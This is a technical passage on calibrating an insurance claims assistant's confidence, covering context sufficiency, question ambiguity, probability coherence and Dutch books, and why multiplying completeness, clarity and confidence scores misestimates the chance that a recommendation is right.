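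A complete set of documents can also be misleading. In another condition, Setiawan replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one, which a count of documents would not detect. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on stated confidence in systems that retrieve documents, sorts passages into four groups that a simple count would treat the same: those that support the right answer, those that support a wrong one, those on the right topic that don't settle the question, and irrelevant ones.

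### Kinds of ambiguity

An ambiguity score of 0.10 can also reflect different problems. A claimant who insures two phones may write "my phone was stolen", which could mean either one. A request may be clear but the rule may not cover it, as when a policy written for bicycles doesn't mention electric scooters. Or the request and the rule may both be clear, but experienced claims handlers still disagree about whether a leak counts as "sudden".

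The claimant can say which phone it was, but only someone with authority over the policy can decide how it applies to scooters. For this reason, the content-moderation system in *LLM Performance Predictors* flags policy gaps separately from missing evidence. Disagreement among experts differs from both because it limits how accurate any system can be. If 70% of handlers would pay a claim and the insurer grades the recommendation against one handler chosen at random, no model can have more than a 70% chance of being right on that claim.

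Grading rules can make ambiguous questions the easiest to get right. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tested five models on yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, such as whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages. Either answer counted as correct when the evidence conflicted, so every model scored 100% on those questions. On the 18 test questions with a single right answer, accuracy was between 17% and 56%. Multiplying a model's confidence by a clarity score would therefore have lowered the score of answers that were guaranteed to be marked correct.

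On ordinary factual questions, ambiguity was associated with modestly lower accuracy. Qwen3-14B correctly answered 54.8% of the clear questions in the AmbigQA dataset and 49.7% of the ambiguous ones, even though any listed answer to an ambiguous question counted as correct.

### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies completeness in systems that retrieve documents, called the context, and pass them to a model along with a question. It defines a context as sufficient if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in the context. "Plausible" means that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place if the question asks where someone was born.

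The definition does not require knowing the true answer, so a system can apply it before acting, but a context that supports a wrong answer also counts as sufficient. The definition also covers some ambiguity. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to establish his country, because there is a Paris in Texas, but it would be if the context added that he took a train from Paris to Marseille. An insurer that multiplied such a score by a separate clarity score could penalise the same ambiguity twice.

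To label cases automatically, Joren and colleagues prompted Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with instructions and one worked example. The model lists the questions it would have to settle, answers them, and then gives a yes-or-no label. On 115 deliberately difficult, human-labelled pairs of questions and contexts, 93% of its labels were correct. Without the worked example, accuracy was 87%. FLAMe, a smaller model built for evaluation, reached 88%. With only 115 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the best result is wide, from about 87% to 96%.

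They then used Gemini's labels to divide the questions from three datasets. FreshQA asks about current facts, while Musique and HotpotQA often require several facts. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. The models date from May to August 2024, so they are far behind current ones.

| Model | FreshQA, sufficient | FreshQA, insufficient | Musique, sufficient | Musique, insufficient | HotpotQA, sufficient | HotpotQA, insufficient |
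|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1 | 41.2 | 83.4 | 49.5 | 67.5 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 89.1 | 44.1 | 83.4 | 61.4 | 71.9 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1 | 33.3 | 74.0 | 40.4 | 66.7 | 38.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5 | 6.9 | 23.3 | 10.1 | 64.1 | 37.9 |

Joren and colleagues report that the leading models answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Even with sufficient context, the best model got more than a quarter of HotpotQA questions wrong or declined to answer them.

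### Right answers from insufficient context

Joren and colleagues give eight reasons why a model can be right without sufficient context:

- The question has a yes-or-no answer, so a guess is right half the time.
- The question offers only a few choices, such as which of two bands has more members.
- The context contains fragments from which the model can infer the missing link.
- The context contains part of the answer and the model knows the rest.
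- The answer requires cross-referencing so many facts that the rater judged the context insufficient, but the model managed it.
- The question is ambiguous and the model guesses the intended reading.
- The rater or the grader made a mistake.
- The model already knew the answer from its training.

They believe that knowledge from training explains most of the cases. But models also correctly answered some questions that they had got wrong when given no documents.

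Rater mistakes probably explain little of the 40% to 61% accuracy on questions labelled as having insufficient context. If the rater is as accurate on Musique as on the 115 test cases, only about 5% of those questions had sufficient context.

Insurance claims resemble the yes-or-no questions, except that the two answers are not equally likely. If 80% of claims deserve payment, an assistant that always recommends payment is right 80% of the time, even if it sees no documents.

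Accuracy without sufficient context was much lower on a set of questions chosen to depend on the context, where people had labelled sufficiency. GPT-4o answered 23.1% of these questions correctly, and the other four models between 7.7% and 9.6%. These percentages count refusals as not correct, but an escalation rule has to judge the answers a model gives. GPT-4o declined 61.5% of the questions, so 60% of the answers it gave were right. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined half, and 19% of its answers were right. The chance that an answer is wrong when the context is labelled "insufficient" therefore differs greatly between the two models.

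### Combining sufficiency with self-rated confidence

Joren and colleagues also tested whether sufficiency helps to decide which answers to trust. Their rule combined the FLAMe model's yes-or-no label for sufficiency with the answering model's own confidence. For the commercial models, this confidence was a probability stated alongside the answer. For the open models, the researchers estimated it by sampling 20 answers and asking the model several times whether each was correct.

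They fitted a logistic regression, which makes the log odds of a right answer a weighted sum of the signals:

log odds = *a* + *b* × confidence + *c* × sufficiency

Sufficiency is either 1 or 0, and *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted to labelled cases. The system answers only if the result is above a threshold.

For most thresholds, the combined rule was more accurate than confidence alone when both answered the same share of questions. The gains were largest on HotpotQA, at more than 10 percentage points for Gemma when it answered only the questions it was most confident about, and more than 5 points for Gemini when it answered about 70% of all questions.

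For Gemma on Musique, the fitted value of *c* was zero, so the combined rule was identical to using confidence alone. Joren and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's low accuracy of 18.4%, since confidence alone could identify most of the errors. The label was still related to accuracy, as Gemma was right more than twice as often with sufficient context as without it. A signal can therefore predict errors by itself but add nothing to a formula that already includes confidence. A fixed formula applies the completeness factor even when it adds nothing.

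### Partial coverage

Joren and colleagues' label is binary, so a context that covers most of a question counts as insufficient. They suggested a graded score as future work, and later studies have begun to look at partial coverage. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) wrote three-part questions and supplied reference material for one, two or all three parts. In this small pilot of 30 cases, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%.

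Adding one sentence to the prompt, telling the models to answer only from the material, cut these rates to 0% and 6%. The effect of a missing document therefore depends partly on the prompt. If an insurer adds such a sentence, a completeness score of 0.80 corresponds to a different risk of error than before.

Finer grading is also harder to do reliably. Mohammadi found that people and models could easily tell whether an answer addressed a part of the question, but had trouble with answers that slightly overstated the material, such as turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into a flat "no". When a stronger model graded the same answers from Claude, the measured rate of such overstatements rose from 2% to 17%. A severity rating of 0.80 from one grading model may therefore not indicate the same severity as 0.80 from another.

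*Knowing What's Missing* (2025) instead asks a model several times to name what is missing, then checks the resulting claim against the context. This produces both a verdict and a description of the gap. The description is more useful to an insurer deciding whether a missing field matters.

### Detecting ambiguous questions

In *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Shi, Castellucci and colleagues (2025) found that asking older models, Llama 2 and Flan-T5, whether a question was ambiguous worked little better than chance. They instead had the model list plausible answers several times and trained a small classifier on how often each answer appeared. With Llama 2 70B, the classifier correctly classified 70.8% of questions on short stories, 64.6% of general questions and 61.6% of questions about financial reports, compared with 51%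 to 53% for random guessing.

They then computed confidence in an answer by multiplying its frequency by the probability that the question was unambiguous. Both factors come from the same sampled answers, so disagreement among those answers can lower the confidence twice.

Ambiguity has remained difficult to detect. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a classifier on several measures of newer models' uncertainty. Its AUROC (0.5 is chance) was 0.69 to 0.73 on AmbigQA and about 0.62 on trivia questions. An insurer with an ambiguity detector this weak would score many clear claims as less clear than some ambiguous ones.

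*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) notes that people's labels of ambiguity are subjective, and that a question they call ambiguous may not be ambiguous to the model. The paper tests for ambiguity by clarifying the question and sampling new answers. If the model's uncertainty drops sharply, ambiguity was probably the cause.

Even a weak ambiguity signal can help predict errors if a fitted model determines how it is used. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained two error predictors, one for ambiguous questions and one for clear ones, and weighted their outputs by the estimated probability of ambiguity. They measured performance by the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for rejecting answers at random and 1 for rejecting every wrong answer first. For Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, this method raised the ratio from 0.42 to 0.51 when the only other signal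 was the spread of meanings among sampled answers. When six uncertainty measures were already in use, the ratio rose only from 0.555 to 0.571. These figures may be slightly optimistic because the predictors were tuned and evaluated on the same questions.

A higher ambiguity score can be a reason to trust a model's answer more. For example, both 256 and 21 are acceptable answers to the question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?", depending on whether one counts the levels after the difficulty stops rising. A predictor that used only the spread of answers put the probability of an error at 73.8%. One that also used the ambiguity estimate put it at 0.0%, and the model's answer was acceptable.

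### Questions with several valid answers

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous questions from questions with several right answers. Its dataset has 539 questions in three versions. One version has a single right answer. Another asks for any one of several right answers, such as one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The third leaves out a necessary detail, so the right response is to ask for clarification. The table gives the AUROC of stated confidence when the model rates its answer in a second call.

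| Model | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Stated confidence became less useful for every model. The drop was largest for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, which had started highest. GPT-4.1 made only 28 mistakes on the questions with one right answer, so its figure of 0.92 is not very precise, but the drop is large. The newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 showed the same pattern on the prediction rejection ratio. For GPT-5.6, the ratio fell from 0.48 to 0.21 when questions had several right answers and to 0.39 when unclear questions were included.

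Confidence based on agreement among samples can be too low when a question has several correct answers and too high when a question is unclear. If a question has four equally good answers and the model gives each equally often, each answer gets a confidence of about 0.25 even though it is correct. If a question is unclear, the model may give the same answer every time, based on one reading, and so get high confidence when it should have asked what the user meant. The models asked for clarification on at most 3.5% of unclear questions, and GPT-4.1 never did. However, their prompt included an instruction to give only the answer, which discourages asking.

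*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that ambiguity estimates should therefore measure uncertainty over plausible readings of the question, which the system generates without relying on answers. This also saves computation when the system is going to ask for clarification anyway. With this method, the insurer's assistant would list what "my phone" could refer to before recommending anything.

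### Whether stated confidence already reflects missing information

A completeness score adds information if the assistant's stated confidence doesn't already fall when a document is missing. Otherwise, multiplying confidence by the score counts the missing document twice. Joren and colleagues' results suggest that the score adds information on HotpotQA, where using a sufficiency label with confidence improved on confidence alone, but not for Gemma on Musique.

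Few studies test this directly. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 medical exam questions, with and without warnings that clinical details might be incomplete. The warnings barely changed accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 82% and 84%, and its stated confidence was slightly lower. But the researchers removed nothing from the questions when they added the warnings, so there was no reason for confidence to fall. In a second test, they replaced the right option with "insufficient information", and some models still chose wrong options with high confidence. That tests whether a model can detect that no option fits, which is different from detecting a gap in a patient's record.

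van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, did remove information. He cut the passage that accompanied each question to a fraction of its length and asked GPT-4o mini the question ten times at each of five levels. Confidence here was the share of samples that gave the most common answer, so the result applies only indirectly to stated confidence. Among 148 questions that depended strongly on the passage, removing it brought accuracy down to 0.05, while confidence fell only to 0.52.

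The way those 148 questions were chosen guaranteed a large fall in accuracy. It also required the model's answers to vary without the passage, which excluded the cases where confidence is most misleading. One excluded question asked what AFC stands for. The model answered "American Football Conference" every time when it had an article about the Super Bowl, and named the Asian football body every time when it didn't. The model was consistently right with the passage and consistently wrong without it on 41 of the 400 questions in the full sample.

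Adding irrelevant text can raise stated confidence. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, took Qwen3-32B's reasoning on mathematics problems, cut off the end, and asked the model how confident it was in the partial solution. They varied only the text before the problem. The share of solutions that received the highest confidence rating rose from 62.0% with nothing added to 90.4% when the same problems followed about 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays. The test used artificial padding, but it suggests that a long claims file could raise the assistant's confidence even if nothing in it is relevant.

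An insurer can measure how missing documents affect its own cases by taking closed claims with known correct outcomes, removing one document at a time, and running the assistant again. The change in stated confidence shows how far the assistant already accounts for the missing document, and the share of recommendations that are still correct gives its accuracy without that document. The completeness score could then weight a missing police report differently from a missing duplicate receipt.

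## Coherence: when a combination formula can be right at all

Suppose the insurer's assistant gives a probability of 0.90 that its recommendation is right and, in a separate call, a probability of 0.30 that it is wrong. Exactly one of these must be true, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.20. A set of probabilities is coherent if some probability distribution agrees with all of them, so these two are incoherent.

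The mismatch can change whether the claim is escalated. A rule that escalates when the chance of being right is below 0.75 lets the claim through, but the logically equivalent rule that escalates when the chance of being wrong is above 0.25 sends it to a person.

### A bet that always loses

The classic argument for coherence treats each probability as a price. Suppose one ticket pays 1 euro if the recommendation is right and another pays 1 euro if it is wrong. Someone who accepts both of the assistant's answers should be willing to pay 0.90 euros for the first and 0.30 for the second. The pair costs 1.20 euros and exactly one ticket pays out, so the buyer loses 0.20 whatever happens. If the two probabilities added up to less than 1, someone who sold both tickets at those prices would also be certain to lose money.

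A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities for a finite collection of events are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses this to measure incoherence as the largest profit an opponent can guarantee per unit staked. If each 1-euro ticket counts as a stake of 1, the opponent here makes 0.20 on a stake of 2, or 0.10 per unit.

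That figure is also the smallest correction that would make the answers coherent. Changing them to 0.80 and 0.20 moves each by 0.10, and they would still be incoherent if both moved by less. So at least one of the answers is off by 0.10 or more, and the insurer can work this out without knowing whether the recommendation was right.

### How coherence differs from calibration

An assistant that always states 0.90 for "right" and 0.10 for "wrong" is coherent, but it is badly calibrated if only 60% of its recommendations are right. An opponent could not guarantee a profit on any single claim, but would make money by betting against the assistant over many claims.

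Calibrated forecasts can also be incoherent when taken together. The graded score for the ten imaginary claims was calibrated, at 0.80 for five claims and 0.40 for the other five. Suppose a second forecaster knows only that 40% of all recommendations are wrong, so it states a 0.40 probability of "wrong" every time. This forecaster is calibrated too, but the two probabilities add up to 1.20 for the first five claims and 0.80 for the rest. The sums differ from 1 because only the first forecaster has information about the individual claims. These differences cancel over all ten claims, so checking each forecaster's calibration separately would not reveal them.

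### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved a theorem that connects coherence and calibration. His forecaster is a coherent Bayesian, who holds a single probability distribution over all observable events and conditions it on what has happened so far. Each day the forecaster states a probability of rain for the next day and then learns whether it rained.

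Suppose we check the forecasts on some of the days, chosen using only what the forecaster knew before each outcome, such as every day with a forecast close to 0.30. The forecaster must be certain that, if the number of chosen days grows without limit, the share of rainy days among them will approach their average forecast. This is because the difference between each outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) and its forecast has an expected value of zero given the past, so the differences average out.

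The forecaster is certain but may still be wrong. In a published comment on the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane described a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day, a belief that is coherent but will soon prove wrong.

Dawid found his own result troubling. A coherent forecaster has to give zero probability to being miscalibrated in the long run, however strong the evidence, and cannot correct new forecasts in light of past errors without becoming incoherent. He saw no such difficulty for a statistical system, such as one for medical diagnosis, because its users can modify or discard it when its predictions fail. An insurer can do the same with a language model. The theorem is no reason to trust the model's stated confidence, since the model does not learn the outcome of each claim before assessing the next, and its separate answers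 may not come from a single distribution.

### Tests on language models

Developers mostly train and evaluate language models one answer at a time (Pres, Li and colleagues, *Position*, 2026), so related answers need not agree. The simplest test is to ask a question and its opposite. Li, He and Li did this in *Beyond Calibration* (2026) for 160 items, each with three possible labels. For example, a text might support a statement, contradict it or do neither. They asked separately whether each label applied and whether it did not.

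The probabilities given to a statement and its negation should add up to 1. Across 480 such pairs, the sums of the probabilities stated by Qwen3.8-27B were off by 0.122 on average, compared with 0.293 for probabilities taken from the first token of its answer and 0.064 for Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Most of Qwen's stated pairs had sums close to 1, but in 47 pairs it gave both the statement and its negation more than 0.5, and in 10 it gave both less than 0.5. Jev's probabilities for the three labels, however, added up to 1.14 on average, when they should total 1 because exactly one label applies. The paper advises against mixing probabilities from different forms of question in one decision rule.

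Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about 14 events, each in a separate session. In one case, the stated probabilities for two neighbouring ranges added up to 0.7833 (0.4000 and 0.3833), but the stated probability for the two ranges together was 0.8167. The average guaranteed profit ran from 0.002 per unit staked for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, about twice the 0.10 in the insurer's example. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

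Even GPT-OSS-120B became much less coherent when the prompt contained an irrelevant remark, such as a user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Its incoherence almost disappeared when the researchers asked about all 14 events in one prompt. But a model shown all the options together can make its numbers add up by simple arithmetic (*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, 2025), so this result does not show that its separate answers would be reliable.

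Recent models do well on some basic rules. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five models broke the rule that two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone in 0% to 10% of cases. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models on a harder one, the law of total probability. Suppose a news source is careful with probability 0.7, and that its report is true with probability 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. The overall probability that the report is true must then be

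0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

Potash asked for the parts and the total in separate calls and measured the gap between the stated and calculated totals in log odds. In this example, a stated total of 0.80 would give a gap of 0.12, the average for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6.1 Sol had the smallest average gap, at 0.08, and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest, at 0.37. Most models were nearly exact on plain calculations, and the gaps were largest when models had to judge several linked claims. Longer reasoning was not associated with smaller gaps.

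Some of the gaps were noise. GLM 5.3's gaps mostly changed with the wording of the question, so averaging several answers would reduce them, but Gemini 3.8 Flash had gaps that persisted across wordings. For all seven models, larger gaps went with larger errors. Gemini's average error was 1.68 when the gap was above 0.5 and 0.41 when it was at most 0.1. Part of this link is unavoidable, because two answers that disagree cannot both be right. Still, an insurer could use a large gap as a warning sign before it knows the outcome of a claim.

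A confidence measure can also pass a coherence test without being informative. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) gave a Qwen reasoning model questions that take two steps to answer, then gave it the answer to the first step, which should make the question easier. Yet confidence based on agreement among 16 samples fell for 31% of the questions. Stated confidence fell for only 4.9%, but only because it was nearly always close to the maximum.

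The same stated confidence did very badly when the model rated different answers to one question. Only one answer could be right, so the ratings should have added up to 1, but their sum was off by about 5 on average because the model rated several incompatible answers as almost certain. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) also found that larger models appeared more coherent partly because their probabilities were more extreme.

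### Experts whose probabilities can be taken at face value

Coherence also applies to formulas that combine probabilities. In *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions*, Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995) asked when a formula could be the correct way to combine two experts' probabilities for the same event. They define an expert as someone whose probability a decision-maker would adopt unchanged after hearing only that probability.

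This follows from two assumptions. The first is that the decision-maker and the expert once had the same information and the same probabilities for everything relevant. The second is that only the expert has learned something new since then. If *A* is the event and *X* is the new information, the expert reports P(*A* | *X*).

Suppose *A* is that the insurer should pay a claim, and a claims adjuster reports 0.80. She may have seen convincing photographs or spoken to a witness, and either would have led her to the same number. The insurer does not know which it was. But the probability is 0.80 in both cases, so it is still 0.80 when the insurer averages over them. The same reasoning works for any number of possible findings, which gives

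P(*A* | report) = report

This has the same form as the definition of calibration, E[*Y* | *S*] = *S*. Dawid and colleagues point out that the first is about a person's beliefs and the second is about frequencies over many cases, but the mathematics is identical. Their results therefore apply to any scores that are each calibrated for the same event, even if the scores don't come from experts.

One of their examples is an insurance broker whose tables show that 11% of 42-year-olds and 18% of travelling salesmen have a motor accident each year. Both figures are correct for their groups, but the broker needs the probability for a 42-year-old travelling salesman, which the tables do not give.

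Several statisticians who commented on the paper doubted that such experts exist. Simon French objected that the definition makes the expert and the decision-maker clones in matters of belief. Kevin McConway thought the framework might suit problems like the broker's better than it suits real experts. Dawid and Mortera replied that a forecaster who does not meet the definition can be made to meet it by replacing each number the forecaster states with how often the event happens when the forecaster states that number.

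Before applying the framework, the insurer would need to replace its completeness score of 0.80 with the share of recommendations that were right among claims with that score.

### Two conditions for a combination formula

Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be two calibrated scores for the same event, and let *F*(*r*₁, *r*₂) be the formula that combines them. The formula is correct if it always equals P(*A* | *r*₁, *r*₂), the probability of the event given both scores. It then has to meet two conditions:

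0 ≤ *F* ≤ 1

E[*F* | *r*₁] = *r*₁ and E[*F* | *r*₂] = *r*₂

The first condition only requires the formula's result to be between 0 and 1. The second requires the results for all cases with a given individual score to average to that score. For example, take every claim where the first score is 0.80. Because the score is calibrated, the recommendations are right for 80% of these claims. The second score divides the claims into groups, and a correct formula gives the share of right recommendations in each group. The average of those shares, weighted by group size, must therefore be 80%.

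The table shows 100 invented claims with two scores, each either 0.80 or 0.40.

| | Second score 0.80 | Second score 0.40 | All claims in the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| First score 0.80 | 28 of 30 right | 12 of 20 right | 40 of 50 right |
| First score 0.40 | 12 of 20 right | 8 of 30 right | 20 of 50 right |
| All claims in the column | 40 of 50 right | 20 of 50 right | 60 of 100 right |

Both scores are calibrated. The correct formula gives 0.93 when both are 0.80, 0.60 when they differ, and 0.27 when both are 0.40. In the top row, the formula's average is (30 × 0.933 + 20 × 0.60) / 50, or 0.80, as the second condition requires.

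A cautious designer might instead take the lower of the two scores. The combined score would be 0.80 for the 30 claims where both scores are 0.80, and 0.40 for the other 20 in the top row. The average is (30 × 0.80 + 20 × 0.40) / 50, or 0.64, so the formula fails the test. Products, averages and formulas based on log odds must pass the same test.

Dawid and colleagues also show that the two conditions are sufficient. If a formula meets them for some distribution of scores, we can construct a set of cases where it is correct by letting the event occur with probability *F* for each pair of scores. A combination formula is coherent if it is correct for at least one such distribution, excluding the trivial case where the scores always agree.

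### Several formulas can fit the same scores

The conditions can rule a formula out, but they usually don't determine which one is correct. With the same numbers of claims in each cell, the recommendations could have been right as follows:

| Both scores 0.80 | Scores differ (each cell) | Both scores 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 30 | 10 of 20 | 10 of 30 |
| 28 of 30 | 12 of 20 | 8 of 30 |
| 24 of 30 | 16 of 20 | 4 of 30 |

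Both scores are calibrated in every row, but when both are 0.80 the combined probability can be 1.00, 0.93 or 0.80, depending on how the information behind them overlaps and interacts. The insurer would need labelled claims to find out which applies.

Coherent formulas can look absurd. Suppose two calibrated scores are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Dawid and colleagues note that the only correct formula then gives 1 if the scores add up to more than 1, and 0 otherwise. If the first score is 0.80, the total exceeds 1 whenever the second is above 0.20, which happens in 80% of cases, so the second condition holds. Robert Winkler, another commentator, called results of this kind seemingly pathological. Dawid and Mortera answered that two pieces of information can settle a question together even if neither does so alone.

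For some pairs of scores, no formula can respect both. Suppose the two scores always fall on opposite sides of 0.5. Among claims where the first score is above 0.5, more than half of the recommendations must be right if the first score is calibrated, but fewer than half if the second is. At least one of the scores is therefore miscalibrated, and the insurer would have to correct it before looking for a formula.

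### When an incoherent formula can still help

All of this assumes that the individual scores are calibrated. In *Combining Predictive Distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) extended the definition of a coherent formula to forecasts of any numerical quantity. They also explained that coherence has limited practical relevance because real forecasts are "hardly ever ideal", so a flexible formula may be useful, or even necessary, even if it is incoherent.

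Taking the lower of two scores shows how this can happen. If both scores are calibrated, the combined score is too low. But suppose the first score is overconfident, and only 64% of recommendations are right when it is 0.80. With the same number of claims in each cell, the formula's average of 0.64 for those claims would be correct. The insurer could discover this only by checking outcomes. If a new model or prompt later removed the overconfidence, the same formula would give combined scores that are too low.

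## Multiplying the scores

The insurer multiplies its three scores to get a composite score of 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.648. The scores meet none of the conditions under which probabilities can be multiplied to find the chance that several things all go well.

### The chain rule

The rule is called the chain rule. Let *K* mean that the file holds everything the decision needs, *L* that the claim has a single reading, and *R* that the recommendation is right. The probability that all three are true is

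P(*K*, *L* and *R*) = P(*K*) × P(*L* | *K*) × P(*R* | *K*, *L*)

This leaves out every recommendation that is right in spite of a missing document or an ambiguity. The insurer wants those too, because it cares only whether the recommendation is right. Their share depends on the residual accuracy, written *a* here, which is how often the model is right when *K* and *L* are not both true. The full formula is

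P(*R*) = P(*K*) × P(*L* | *K*) × P(*R* | *K*, *L*) + [1 − P(*K*) × P(*L* | *K*)] × *a*

So the product of the three scores equals the probability of a right recommendation only if:

- the completeness score is the probability that the file holds everything needed;
- the clarity score is the probability of a single reading among claims with complete files;
- the confidence is the probability of being right among claims that are both complete and clear;
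- the residual accuracy is zero.

Suppose the first three conditions hold, and take 1,000 claims like the one in the example. Of these, 800 have complete files, and 720 of the 800 are also clear. The assistant is right on 90% of the 720, or 648 claims. That leaves 280 claims with a gap or an ambiguity. If the assistant is right on 45% of them, a little worse than tossing a coin, it gets another 126 right:

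0.648 + 0.28 × 0.45 = 0.774

The insurer's threshold is 0.75. The product of the scores falls below it, so the claim goes to a person, even though the probability that the product was meant to represent is high enough to let the claim through.

The decision changes once the residual accuracy passes about 36%, since (0.75 − 0.648) / 0.28 = 0.364. Joren and colleagues found that leading models were right 35–62% of the time with insufficient context. Using that range as the residual accuracy gives a probability between 0.746 and 0.822, nearly all of it above the 0.75 threshold.

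The figure of 0.45 averages two kinds of claim. Of the 280 claims, 200 are incomplete and 80 are complete but ambiguous. The assistant's 126 correct answers could consist of 80 on the incomplete claims (40%) and 46 on the ambiguous ones (57.5%). If a better upload form then reduced the number of incomplete claims, the average would rise towards 57.5% even if the assistant had not changed.

### Where zero is plausible

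A residual accuracy of zero is an odd assumption when the only choices are payment and refusal. It would mean that the assistant is wrong about every claim with a gap, so an insurer could decide all of those claims correctly by doing the opposite of what the assistant chose.

Zero is more reasonable when an answer has thousands of possible values and each step depends on the one before it, as in Layerup's calculation for foreign-language documents. If the software misreads a diagnosis, the translation is unlikely to be right by accident, so multiplying 90% by 90% to get 81% loses very little accuracy. The two errors don't have to be independent, provided the 90% for translation was measured on text that the software had read correctly, because that is the conditional probability in the chain rule. If it was measured on raw scans, it would already include the reading errors, and multiplying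 would count them twice.

The same distinction applies in automated reasoning. A program that derives a conclusion from several uncertain premises can multiply their probabilities if the premises are independent. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) points out that the product is the probability that this one derivation holds. The conclusion may be true for some other reason, so its probability needs a separate model.

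AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks are an intermediate case. Multiplying their confidence across steps is valid only if a failed step can't be repaired later, and Lin and colleagues note that agents break this condition when they retry a failed tool call or change their plan. An answer can also be right even if an earlier error is never repaired. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (2025) scored dialogue and tool-assisted reasoning step by step and found correct answers that came from faulty reasoning.

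### Doubts with a common cause

Even with no residual accuracy, a product can be wrong because the factors are related. Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent with two steps, each of which succeeds half the time. The agent states a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.5 for each step, so the product is 0.25. Now suppose a single coin toss decides both steps. The product is still 0.25, but the agent completes the task half the time if both steps succeed on heads, and never if the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails.

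For any two events, the exact relation is

P(both) = P(first) × P(second) + covariance

where the covariance is positive if the events tend to happen together. It is 0.25 for the first agent and −0.25 for the second. The chain rule takes account of this through its conditional probabilities, but a system that scores each factor separately usually doesn't have them.

The insurer's clarity score has this problem. Suppose 90% of all claims are clear, rather than 90% of the complete ones. The share that is both complete and clear could then be anything from 70% to 80%. It is 80% if every ambiguous claim is ambiguous because something is missing, such as a police report that would have shown which of two phones the thief took. Every complete claim is then clear, so the clarity factor should be 1. With the same accuracies as before, the assistant would be right on 720 of the 800 complete claims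 and 90 of the other 200, or 81% of all claims. The product is still 0.648, partly because one missing report lowers both the completeness score and the clarity score.

If the designer knows which requirements two scores share, the correction is simple. Suppose a completeness check needs a legible scan and a full set of documents, and a clarity check needs the same legible scan and an unambiguous description. If each of these three requirements is independently met with probability 0.90, each check passes with probability 0.81. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.656, but the probability that both checks pass is 0.90³, or 0.729. Tammet and colleagues get the right answer by dividing the product by 0.90, the probability of the shared requirement, so that this requirement is counted only once. Their method needs a record of which requirements each score depends on, because this can't be worked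 out from the two values of 0.81.

Layerup's cascade multiplier adjusts in the other direction, increasing the penalty when a poor scan coincides with an income mismatch. The larger penalty could be right, because a mismatch is harder to resolve if one of the sources is unreadable. But the mismatch can also come from a digit misread in the poor scan, in which case there is only one problem to penalize. Only the outcomes of such cases could show which happens more often.

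### Discounting a calibrated confidence

If the model's stated confidence is already calibrated over all the claims it handles, multiplying it by a completeness or clarity score must make its calibration worse.

Let *C* be the stated confidence, *Y* the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and *F* the discount, which is never above 1. In the insurer's formula, *F* is completeness times clarity. Because *C* is calibrated,

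E[*Y* | *C*] = *C*, and therefore E[*C*] = E[*Y*]

The discount lowers each score by *C* − *CF* = *C*(1 − *F*). This is never negative, and it is positive whenever *F* is below 1 and *C* is above 0. If that happens in any share of the cases, the average reduction is positive, so

E[*CF*] < E[*C*] = E[*Y*]

The discounted score therefore can't be calibrated. The proof doesn't depend on how *F* is related to *C*, or on how well *F* measures completeness. Multiplying a calibrated confidence by even a perfect indicator of missing documents makes it too low on average.

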